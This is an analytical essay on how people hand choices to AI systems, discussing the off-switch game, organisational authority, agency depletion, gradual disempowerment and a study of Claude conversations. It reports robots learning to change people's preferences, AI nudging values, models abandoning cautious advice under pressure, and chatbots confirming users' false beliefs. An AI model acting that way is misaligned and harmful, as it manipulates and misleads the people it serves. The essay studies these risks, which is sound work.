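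Chang's hard choices are different, because law and philosophy are far apart in kind even if neither is better overall. Benavoli and colleagues come closer to this by giving the human several competing utilities, which could stand for security and excitement. If one career is better for security and the other for excitement, neither dominates, and the robot has no best move. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer to humans more often here, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, but they don't prove it.

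### A human who is still learning

The off-switch game is played once, with a human whose error rate never changes. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, the human instead learns her preferences by trying things. Their result suggests that deferring to her has an extra benefit, since she may become a better judge.

Suppose again that p = 0.6 and that she errs 45% of the time. The robot gets 2 by acting and 1.5 by deferring to her, so in a single round it should act. But suppose that making one decision herself lowers her error rate to 35%. Deferring is then worth 2.5 in every later round, so the robot makes up the 0.5 it lost in the first round by the end of the second and is ahead from the third. If it always acted, she would never improve, and acting would remain the better choice in any single round. This resembles Krakauer's loop between competence and reliance, except that the skill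 she fails to develop here is knowing what she wants.

A robot that takes a person's learning into account can also influence it. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) examines robots that plan around how people learn. In one experiment, the robot worked hard early on to align the person's understanding of the task with its own, and needed to help less later. The paper also covers robots that can change a person's objective, such as which tray she wants to put an object on. According to the paper, robots can be expected to start doing this without anyone programming them to, because changing what someone wants can be part of the best plan.

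The off-switch game has a serious problem if the robot can change the human's preferences, U. The robot could make an action good for her by getting her to like it. If it then deferred to her, she would approve the action, and she would be right to by her new preferences.

Proofs about helpful machines tend to exclude the possibility that the machine changes a person's preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect them. The paper also proves that, without this restriction, learning the best assistance has fundamental limits. Those limits matter for agency transfer because the woman's preferences may well depend on what the system has told her.

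### Formal and real authority

In the off-switch game, a robot that defers to the human leaves her in control, but economists who study organisations have found that having the final say does not always give someone control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to reject any project, but if only her subordinate knows what the projects are worth, she will usually approve the one he recommends.

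Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority depends on who has the information. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. They also examine how overload and urgency affect real authority. For example, a manager who must approve fifty proposals a day but has time to study only five has formal authority over all fifty and real authority over about five.

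The woman with the biology degree never loses formal authority, because nobody can make her take the course. If she cannot judge the plan, the AI system has real authority over her career. Krakauer defines the agent by real authority and ignores formal authority. But formal authority matters because it lets the manager take a decision back. She can study the next proposal properly and reject it, and her subordinate cannot stop her. In this account, real authority moves back and forth as people become better or worse informed. Krakauer's claim that the person cannot take the choice back therefore also requires that she cannot become informed enough to judge.

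She might also have little reason to become informed. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an employer who can let either a worker or an AI system make decisions. The system's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the worker will put effort into understanding the options only if that effort is likely to matter. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel". Athey and colleagues find that an employer who wants the worker to make this effort is more likely to give the worker authority, spend less on making the AI reliable, and adopt an AI that may be biased.

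An employer may want a less reliable AI system if it leads employees to prepare better for the decisions left to them. Suppose a bank's AI is right 90% of the time when it works, and a loan officer decides whenever it doesn't. She is right 85% of the time if she studies the borrowers and 50% if she guesses. If the AI works on 80% of cases, she may decide that studying isn't worth the effort, and the bank gets 82% of its decisions right. If the AI works on only 60% of cases and she therefore studies, the bank gets 88% right.

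In the model, the employer can ensure that the worker stays informed. A person using an AI system in her own life has no employer to do this. She would have to limit the system herself, perhaps by deciding what she thinks before asking it, and she may not notice that she needs to.

Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on people working with AI and found only 14 with direct evidence on who should have decision authority.

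Authority also doesn't have to belong entirely to one party. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats it as a weight α between 0 and 1:

executed decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference is a process the organisation has already validated. The weight depends on the AI's record and the risk involved, not just on the confidence the AI reports. In Dixon's simulations, this adaptive rule did better than five simpler ones, except when the AI was consistently poor. In that case, a rule that pulled decisions straight back toward the reference did best.

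This suits an investment fund, which can move part of its money, better than it suits the woman, who can't average a job in hospital data with one in teaching. She asked the system because she had no plan of her own, so she also has no validated reference to fall back on.

### Who sets the menu

Having the final say gives a person less control if someone else chooses what she sees. Suppose there are a hundred careers the woman could plausibly enter and the system shows her three. She can choose freely among the three, but the system has already rejected the other 97. The human's control is limited in a similar way in the off-switch game. The robot selects the action, and even when it defers to her, she can only approve or stop it, which lets her block bad plans but not choose the goal.

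*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the point to companies that buy AI systems to help managers decide. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision. The vendor has also limited what the system will recommend through training that the company can neither see nor change. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because managers rely on the system and the vendor sets its limits.

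To measure those limits, Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while it monitors the problem or halt production to find the source. Park then added pressure toward the less cautious option, for example by telling the model that the company was close to bankruptcy. The table covers only dilemmas in which a model originally preferred the cautious option.

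| Model | Recommendations that reversed under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama, before the developer's later training | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama, after that training | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two versions of Llama provide the best evidence because they share the same architecture and differ in their later training. That training also changed whose interests the models ranked first. When Park asked them to rank five groups affected by a decision, the earlier version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. The later version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%.

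Buyers may be right to want a model that won't relax about contaminated food, so rigidity isn't necessarily a fault. All four models were small, and larger or newer ones may behave differently. The experiment shows that a vendor's training can change which recommendations managers receive, but it doesn't test whether managers follow them. It also doesn't test whether a system gains real authority by choosing which options managers see, because Park wrote both options in every dilemma.

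### How serving intentions can deplete agency

Suppose a system shows the woman every option and does only what she intends. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that she could still lose agency, because the system's actions also shape what she intends next.

Many safety proposals treat human intentions as a fixed standard outside the system and try to match the system's behaviour to them. Mitelut and colleagues think that intentions and the system's behaviour influence each other. A system that tries to win people's approval can find out what they want and provide it, or it can make their wants simpler and easier to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues expect the second to be easier for a very capable system, even one that is truthful and does not seek power. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they are not. The paper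 cites psychological experiments in which priming gave people a false sense of having caused something.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the loop with a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that yield the same average reward. Without AI, the value she attaches to each action drifts at random, and she still uses all four after 10,000 steps. They then add an AI system that recommends the action it expects her to value most and slightly raises the value she attaches to it. Although each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, she eventually chooses one action almost exclusively. Basing the recommendations only on her original values reduces this effect but doesn't prevent it.

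Such a small nudge can matter because it keeps pushing in the same direction, while random steps mostly cancel out. Ten thousand nudges add up to 50 random steps, and 10,000 random steps typically leave a value about 100 steps from where it started. Raising an action's value also makes the system more likely to recommend it again, so the nudge builds on itself.

Whether real systems behave like this depends on whether their influence is as consistent as the simulation assumes. Mitelut and colleagues built the feedback into the simulation, so their results show its effects but not how common it is. The results also show why ordinary measures could miss the problem. The person with the AI system collected more reward than the person without it because the system had raised the value of what she was choosing, so it would appear to have helped her if help were measured by reward.

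Depletion and commitment also look the same in the simulation. Someone who commits to philosophy, in Chang's sense, will also come to value one option far more than the rest. The number of options she still considers would fall, just as it would if a system had steered her.

### Putting a price on lost options

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should protect agency as a separate objective. They define a person's agency as the total value of the goals available to her, where each goal's value depends on how much it would contribute to her well-being and whether she could achieve it. The system then chooses the action that maximizes the sum of her expected approval and the agency she would have afterwards. When an action makes a goal less valuable, they multiply that goal's remaining value by a penalty factor, ζ.

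Suppose the woman has three possible careers, each worth 5, for a total of 15. A plan raises the value of one to 12 and lowers the others to 2 each. The plain total rises to 16, so the plan appears to increase her agency. With ζ = 0.5, the total is 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, which is below the original 15, so the plan counts as a loss.

But the formula fails in the most serious cases. Suppose another plan raises one career to 16 and eliminates the other two. Their value is now zero, and multiplying it by a penalty leaves it at zero. The total is 16, so the plan counts as a gain, even though ζ was added to prevent gains in one goal from justifying the complete loss of others. Penalizing the size of the drop would avoid this. If the system subtracted half of each drop from the plain total, the second plan would score 16 − 5 = 11.

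Working out what the numbers should be is much harder. The system would have to predict how each action affects every goal a person might later have, and the goals of everyone else it affects. Mitelut and colleagues accept that a perfect calculation may be intractable, and that nobody knows how far ahead to look or how many people to include. As a practical substitute, they suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This might catch a system that restricts what people can read, but it would miss a career plan that subtly makes other careers less appealing, because such a plan violates nobody's rights.

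They also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to make these assessments, because people are bad at judging effects on their own agency. The woman would then rely on a machine to assess how much choice she has left. Her judgment of that has the same weakness as her judgment of careers, and by the logic of the off-switch game, a sufficiently confident system should overrule it.

### What each model counts as a cost

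These models can give different results for the same arrangement because they include different losses. The table applies them to a system that chooses the woman's career for her.

| Model | Cost it counts | What would count against letting the system choose |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer's hitting time | Time | She would find suitable work sooner by choosing herself |
| The off-switch game | Wrong action | She would have stopped enough bad plans to outweigh the good ones she blocked |
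| Athey and colleagues | Lost incentive | She stops learning about careers because her view no longer affects the outcome |
| Mitelut and colleagues | Lost future options | Other careers become harder to enter, or she stops considering them |

A system that is faster and more accurate than she is would pass the first two tests but could still fail the others. The effects can also conflict over time. If she stops learning about careers, her error rate rises, and under the off-switch game there is then a stronger case for the system to make her next decision.

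None of the four treats it as bad in itself that the system chose the woman's career for her. The choice would be acceptable under all four if the system made it quickly and well, she stayed informed, and every other career remained open to her. Someone who shares Chang's view of commitment would still think the woman had missed something.

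## Tools too large to internalise, and whether agency can be taken back

Krakauer argues that a person who has let a tool choose her goals can't go back to choosing them herself if the tool's model is too large to learn. He supports this with a formula for how much of a tool's method a person can internalise, using numbers he picked for illustration.

### Concealment and size

Drivers learn little from satellite navigation because they hear which way to turn but never see the calculation behind it. A large language model would be hard to learn from even if its developer published every number in it, since nobody could work through them all. Krakauer represents concealment as low transparency and size separately, through what he calls a scale gate:

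g = 1 / (1 + m*/B)

Here m* is the size of what the person must learn, and B is her acquisition budget, the amount she is able to learn. The ceiling she can reach is the tool's transparency, τ, multiplied by the gate, g. That ceiling is τ/2 if m* equals B and τ/10 if m* is nine times B.

There is also a floor, f. If the reachable ceiling is below it, nothing she learned survives the loss of the tool. Above it, the share of the method that she keeps is

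(τg − f) / (1 − f)

If τ is 0.9 and the floor is 0.5, some learning survives only if m* is less than 0.8B. With a floor of 0.2, that limit rises to 3.5B. Krakauer uses 0.5 when he classifies tools and 0.2, for the same symbol, in his population model. The size at which a tool becomes too large to learn is therefore more than four times greater in the second case, and neither value comes from data. He also counts size in "blocks" without explaining what a block is, so nobody could work out m* for a real tool.

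Concealment and size call for different remedies. In his figures, satellite navigation is small (150 blocks against a budget of 1,000) but has a transparency of only 0.25. If its makers explained each route well enough to raise that to 0.9, drivers who lost the device would keep about 93% of its benefit instead of none. Publishing the workings of a model with 500 million blocks would achieve almost nothing, because the model would still be far too large to internalise.

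### What a user keeps when the tool is gone

That 93% is what Krakauer calls retained gain, the share of the time saved by a tool that its user goes on saving after losing it:

R = (T_alone − T_after) / (T_alone − T_tool)

In his example, a task takes 200 units of time for someone who never had the tool and about 21 for someone using it. The table gives the retained gain for four of his entries, calculated from his formula with the floor at 0.5.

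| Tool | Transparency | Size to learn (budget 1,000) | Ceiling after the gate | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.93 | 120 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Satellite navigation | 0.25 | 150 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Language model, output verified | 0.90 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Language model, output accepted | 0.90 | 500 million | Almost 0 | 0 |

A person who verifies the language model's output keeps half the method. That raises her chance of success on each attempt from 10% to 52.5%, so the task takes her about 38 units of time without the tool. She still saves 162 of the 179 units the tool saved her, or about 90%. Even a little learning is valuable on this measure, since someone who kept only a tenth of the method would keep about half the time saved.

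Krakauer writes that accepting a model's answers uncritically "diminishes intelligence". The formula cannot represent such a loss because retained gain never falls below zero, so its worst case is a user who ends up no better than she started.

The last two rows describe the same tool, but what the person has to learn is 2.5 million times larger in one than in the other. It seems to be the method behind the answers she checks in the verified case, and the whole model in the accepted case. But the method is the same length whether or not she checks it. If she accepts every answer, she learns nothing because she skips the work, and the size of the model has little to do with that. His equations for skill already account for the skipped work through reliance.

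Taking the choice back might require either amount of learning. The woman with the biology degree needs a way to choose among careers and pursue one, not a model that can also translate Finnish and debug software. If that takes closer to 200 blocks than to 500 million, the amount she has to learn is not much of an obstacle to taking the choice back.

She can take back the choice without matching the system. A defender of the argument may be right that the system gives good career advice because it draws on patterns in millions of working lives, and that no short method would do as well. But in the earlier example, she needed five attempts on average and the system needed two and a half. If she learned enough to be right 60% of the time, she would need about 3.3 attempts, which keeps two thirds of the saving.

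### The argument that the choice cannot return

Krakauer's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To take the policy back, the person must internalise the tool's model of goals and methods.
2. That model has an irreducible size, m*, far larger than her acquisition budget.
3. When m* is that large, nothing she learns survives without the tool, and learning costs far more than continuing to outsource.
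4. The policy therefore stays with the tool.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is also the least convincing. He defines the agent as whoever holds the policy, and even a clumsy policy counts. The woman had one before she consulted the system. She would have to internalise the tool's model only if the policy always went to whichever party finished sooner, and the proof about hitting time gave no reason to believe that.

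The second premise treats a person's learning budget and the tool's irreducible size as fixed. The budget grows with more time, a better teacher or colleagues to share the learning with. Nobody knows the irreducible size of any large model, which is the size left after every possible simplification.

The third premise follows from the formula when m* is very large. In his methods section, however, Krakauer puts the point of no return at m* = B, which doesn't match his gate. With a transparency of 0.9 and a floor of 0.2, a person whose task exactly matched her budget would keep 81% of the time saved.

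Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only while the tool is available. If the company behind the AI system closed tomorrow, the woman would have to choose for herself, however badly. Under the formal rule, the faster of two parties gets the policy, so if the tool is gone, the woman gets it by default.

Krakauer is inconsistent about how strong his conclusion is. In the abstract he writes that agency transfers "irreversibly", but in the main text he calls the result both an absorbing state, meaning one with no way out, and "difficult to reverse". The weaker claim is easier to believe, but it needs evidence about how difficult reversal is, and he offers none.

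### Expensive learning removes the tipping point

Krakauer presents the loss of agency as a counterpart of the collapse of skill, in which a person loses competence at one level of availability and regains it only at a much lower one. An extension of his model makes this comparison awkward. It combines the costs of acquiring memory, operations and policy into a single number, C, and changes the equation for competence, ι, to

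dι/dt = [r / (1 + κC)](1 − x)(τ − ι) − μxι − νCι

The cost slows learning, with a strength set at κ = 0.5, and adds upkeep, set at ν = 0.3, which wears the skill away even if the tool is absent.

When C is zero, the model has the two stable states described earlier. As C rises, skill collapses at lower levels of availability. When C reaches about 0.86, the two thresholds merge, and above that there is only one stable level of competence for any given availability. The hysteresis is then gone, so competence falls smoothly as the tool becomes easier to use and recovers along the same path as it becomes harder to use.

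Krakauer treats the cost of learning a policy as roughly m*/B. If the other two costs are zero, hysteresis disappears when m* reaches about 0.86B, which is close to the 0.8B at which a person stops retaining anything. He says that a tool whose policy nobody can internalise pushes the cost past the point where hysteresis disappears, so his model has none for the tools that the irreversibility argument is about.

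Above the critical cost, the extension predicts low skill for everybody. When the tool is completely unavailable, the equation gives a competence of 0.45 when C is 2 and 0.05 when C is 10. These levels are the same for people who relied on the tool for years and people who never used it, so someone who gives up the tool recovers all the skill they lost, but only to a low level.

If Krakauer dropped the comparison with skill and said only that people can't learn such a policy, he would be describing an ability they never had, which a tool could hardly take from them irreversibly.

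### Whether the person can relearn

A person might be unable to take back a choice because she can no longer learn to make it. Krakauer mostly means this kind of inability, and it probably affects few people. He draws on memory research, which distinguishes how well someone has stored a skill from how easily she can retrieve it. A skill that seems lost may still be stored, and he expects it to return if the tool goes away before the skill has decayed too far.

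The woman's case is easier still, because following a career plan for two years doesn't erase the ability to compare jobs. Relearning would be impossible only if people had never had a workable method of their own and nobody could find one small enough to learn. That may be true of some scientific predictions, but it isn't true of choosing a career, which people did with mixed results long before they had software to help.

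### Whether relearning pays

Relearning a task might be possible but not worthwhile. Krakauer treats this as equivalent to relearning being impossible, writing both that the learning cost "diverges" and that internalising is "economically dominated". If the cost of learning in his population example rose from 10 to 12 units, nobody would have a reason to learn the task, even if the tool failed 60% of the time.

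The effort required can change, however, and people can decide to make it anyway. Schools teach arithmetic to children who have calculators, so society takes on a burden that few ten-year-olds would choose for themselves. Relearning is also easier for people who remember something. The cost formula includes a retained fraction, which Krakauer sets to zero in his example. For someone who had kept half of what she once knew, learning would count for 5 units instead of 10.

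The comparison leaves out any value in making the choice oneself. A parent may spend a weekend planning a holiday because she likes planning, even though an AI system could do it in a minute. If making the choice oneself has value, relearning can be worthwhile even when outsourcing is faster and cheaper.

### Whether other people allow it

A person might be able and willing to make her own choices again but have no opportunity to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to humanity as a whole, even if no AI system seizes power and AI capabilities don't jump suddenly.

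Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies, cultures and states serve people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also by being needed. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share was close to 60% for over a century, so the economy has depended on people as both workers and customers. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes and needs them as soldiers has reason to educate them and give them rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

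If AI becomes a better substitute for people in almost every role, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers can't strike effectively if nobody needs their labour, and a state that taxes the profits of AI companies can ignore its voters. A calculator does arithmetic, but people still have to know when to use arithmetic. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can increasingly do both. This applies Krakauer's distinction between operations and policy to a whole economy.

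Several pressures make it hard to take agency back from AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight becomes less competitive than one that doesn't. People stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, so human skill declines before AI can do the work. As more of social life runs through AI, it becomes harder to avoid, and some activities may become impossible without it, much as people need lawyers to deal with courts. Changes in the economy also affect politics and culture. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of those profits on changing the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible".

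Agency can be hard to take back from a model of any size. A board of directors might know how to run a company without AI and still be unable to, because its investors would leave. Opening up or simplifying the model wouldn't help the board.

Their argument therefore avoids the weakest premise in Krakauer's, but it relies on another demanding premise, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they combine this premise with gradual disempowerment. If AI stopped short of replacing people in some important roles, people would keep the influence that comes with those roles. The argument also implies that people lose bargaining power the longer they wait. While companies and governments still need them as workers, customers and taxpayers, they can demand rules that apply to every firm at once, which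 removes the penalty for going first.

### Whether anyone wants it back

People might also stop wanting to choose. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and that many past societies would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Someone who grew up with an AI system that settled every large decision might find choosing a career without it as odd as choosing blood pressure tablets without a doctor.

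She would be free to leave the arrangement but would never do so. An observer couldn't tell from her contentment whether she had considered the alternative and rejected it, or had never developed a wish for it. One test is whether she can describe what choosing for herself would involve and has tried it at least once. If she passes, her preference for the system deserves some respect.

This kind of permanence depends on what she wants, not on the tool, so it would end if her wants changed. It may still last longest in practice, because people who face the other obstacles still want to remove them.

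### Directing what one cannot replicate

The main objection to the irreversibility argument is that people routinely direct experts, firms and machines whose work they could never do themselves. A homeowner who can't build a roof can still see whether it leaks, get a second quote and dismiss the roofer.

Philosophers of science study this kind of dependence as epistemic opacity. The term comes from Paul Humphreys, and *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* explains it as an inability to survey or verify the steps of a computation, either in practice or in principle. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, distinguishes Humphreys's weak form of opacity from the "essential" form and argues that opacity comes in degrees. A process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. A model with 500 million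 blocks would probably be essentially opaque to any human. Concealment by a company is different, because the company can end it by publishing what it hid. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, likewise argues that some opacity doesn't come from the limits of the person.

Opacity hasn't stopped scientists from working. *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* describes how groups of specialists turn raw measurements from a space telescope into images, with each step relying on the one before. Medicine has gone further, since companies sold aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, takes this example from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who calls useful knowledge without an explanation "intellectual debt". Such debt can be worth taking on, and O'Sullivan adds that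 institutions once did so deliberately, because someone had to acquire a system and decide what to ask it. The institutions therefore still chose the goal, even though they lacked an explanation.

Each way of staying in charge has limits when the expert is an AI system. Judging advice by its results can be slow, because a person who would notice a leaking roof within a month may take years to recognise a poor choice of career. Second opinions help only if they are independent. Suppose two systems each pick the right one of four careers 80% of the time, and their mistakes fall evenly on the other three. If they err independently, they are right about 98% of the time when they agree. If the second is in effect a copy of the first, they are still right only 80% of the time. Stopping works immediately, but the person then needs another plan.

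### A proof too long to read

A mathematical proof released in November 2026 was an extreme test of this objection. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI system Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with no paper for people to read. A written version runs to 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). At 20 pages a day, a mathematician would need more than eight years to read it.

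A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The volunteers confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people reported.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one.
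4. The proof is valid according to several independently written checkers.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland used an AI coding tool, also made by Anthropic, to run the checks, but the verdicts came from separate checking programs.

In Krakauer's terms, m* was far beyond anyone's budget and the gate was shut. Mathematicians still knew that the task had reached its goal, which they had set long before the tool existed. They had to understand the statement and have grounds to trust the checkers, but they could do both without rebuilding the method in their minds.

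Checking has drawbacks that this success can hide. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, accepts results verified in Lean but writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". Mathematicians already depended on one another in this way. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can personally verify every result, and presents Lean as a remedy. De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it.

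Their complaint matters more for agency than for correctness. New questions in mathematics often come from understanding old answers. If mathematicians could check every proof but understand none of them, they would keep control of the goals they already had but might become worse at finding new ones.

The lack of understanding may be temporary. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, which treats understanding as something that can come later. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a shortened version of the proof five days after the original. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, though it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The first version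 of a method can therefore be far larger than necessary, and AI tools can help people reduce it.

Readable work isn't necessarily easier to check, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and that appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. One expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, its host reported that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

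### Checking without a settled goal

The Riemann case counts against the claim that people can't direct what they can't internalise, but it doesn't meet Krakauer's first condition because nobody was uncertain about the goal. Mathematicians had a precise statement, and the checkers could compare the result with it.

Even in mathematics, a successful check means little if it tests the wrong statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains which tests people should run before trusting Lean code written by AI. A passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) concerns 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code a month earlier. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the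 paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have thought that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

The woman has no theorem to compare her career plan with. How much she can check depends on why she is uncertain. If she lacks facts, such as which career offers secure work near home, she can check much of the plan herself by looking up vacancies and train times.

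If she hasn't yet discovered some of her preferences, she can check less, and more slowly. She may recognise a wrong job after a week of shadowing someone who does it, even if she can't describe the right one. The off-switch game relies on this ability. Stopping requires even less, since she can abandon a plan that makes her miserable without knowing what should replace it.

If her values haven't formed yet, checking may fail completely. If she would come to value whichever career she entered, as in the earlier example, no result could count against the system's recommendation. Comparing several systems wouldn't help either, because she would have no formed values for their recommendations to match or miss.

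The size of the tool's model doesn't matter in that last case either. If Chang is right that a person can settle such a choice by committing to one option, the system has no answer that the woman lacks, so she doesn't need a method from it. She could take the choice back by making it herself, and Krakauer's scale gate wouldn't prevent that.

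## Evidence that people hand over choices as well as tasks

Krakauer's table of evidence leaves out agency transfer, and none of the experiments he proposes would detect it. To detect it, a study would have to show a tool setting a goal, a person acting on that goal, and the person sticking to it after getting a good reason to reconsider. If the person had no such reason, the study could not distinguish blind obedience from informed agreement.

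Two experiments described earlier each partly address whether people hand over choices as well as tasks. In the British trial, most people who discussed careers with an AI system later reported following its advice, but many may have already had their own goals, and nobody gave them a reason to change their plans. In the other experiment, a language model wrote people's personal goals for them, but they acted on those goals less often than on goals they wrote themselves.

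### What people let an AI system decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people hand over outside experiments by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations and summarised the patterns in them. In a validation test, over 95% of the ratings came within one level of a human's rating, though that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

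The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone away from the truth or from her own values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- Reality distortion: the AI system leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- Value judgement distortion: she knows it is a forest, but adopts the system's view of whether it matters more than the local economy.
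- Action distortion: she wants to protect the forest, but has the system write her public comment, and the comment doesn't express her position.

The study's action distortion scale comes closest to measuring agency transfer. At the lowest level, the system helps someone clarify her goals or does technical chores for her. In a mild case, someone asks whether to send a message now. In moderate cases, people regularly hand over significant decisions, and in severe cases they hand over many decisions in several parts of their lives.

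Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.076%. But at the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases of potential reality distortion daily.

The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The low overall rate is therefore partly due to how often people use Claude to write code.

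In one group of severe cases, people asked the system what to say to someone they were attracted to, often across 50 to 100 exchanges. It gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. They appeared to send the messages mostly unchanged and came back for the next one. Other people asked for detailed instructions about medical treatment, money and raising their children. Some consulted it about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first.

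People usually handed over decisions without being pushed by the system. They asked for scripts and orders, usually accepted them, and returned at the next decision. Potential and actual harm were more common among people who treated the system as an authority, depended on it, felt attached to it or were in distress. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, so some of the people handing over the most decisions may be the least able to judge the answers.

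Sharma and colleagues' results show that people hand over personal decisions, but not how many of those decisions were about goals. A man who asks what to text a woman already knows that he wants to go out with her, so the system supplies only the means, as satellite navigation supplies only the route. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband, and leaves because the system told her to, has come much closer to letting it choose the goal. The ratings put both kinds of request on the same scale, and Sharma and colleagues didn't measure how uncertain people were about what they wanted.

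### When handing over a decision does harm

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or what she did afterwards. They compare this potential to a doctor's position. A doctor controls which medicines a patient can get and shapes what she understands about her own health. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower her, but that potential does her no harm if the doctor acts in what she considers her best interest.

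Conversations counted as actual disempowerment when people acted on a false belief or regretted what they had done. Actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. People ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed what the system had confirmed. Actual action distortion appeared in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations. These people had typically sent partners, exes or relatives messages that the system wrote. Some said afterwards that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

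These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. But regret is an imperfect sign that a person acted against her values. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is bad, and they may blame the chatbot for a breakup that would have happened anyway.

In this framework, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to perceive the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, so she can still see the world accurately and go where she wants. Krakauer's worry is much broader, because he counts any loss of unaided competence against the tool. The framework also suggests which skills most need protecting. A person can safely forget long division, but if she forgets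 how to compare two jobs and notice which one she would rather have, she may be unable to judge the advice she gets.

Disempowerment and agency transfer can also occur without each other. If the woman with the biology degree follows her AI system's plan to the letter and the plan suits her values, the system holds the policy, but by this definition she isn't disempowered. Sharma and colleagues state that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself. If a man becomes convinced, with a chatbot's encouragement, that his neighbours are spying on him and decides for himself to confront them, he still holds the policy but is disempowered because his picture of the world is wrong.

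The definition works poorly for people who don't yet know what they value. It classifies an action by whether it fits the person's own values, which the researchers think each person has to discover for herself. If the woman would come to value whichever career she entered, nothing she did on the system's advice would count as misaligned, even if she did very little of the choosing herself.

### What users approve of

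People seem to like conversations in which they hand over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

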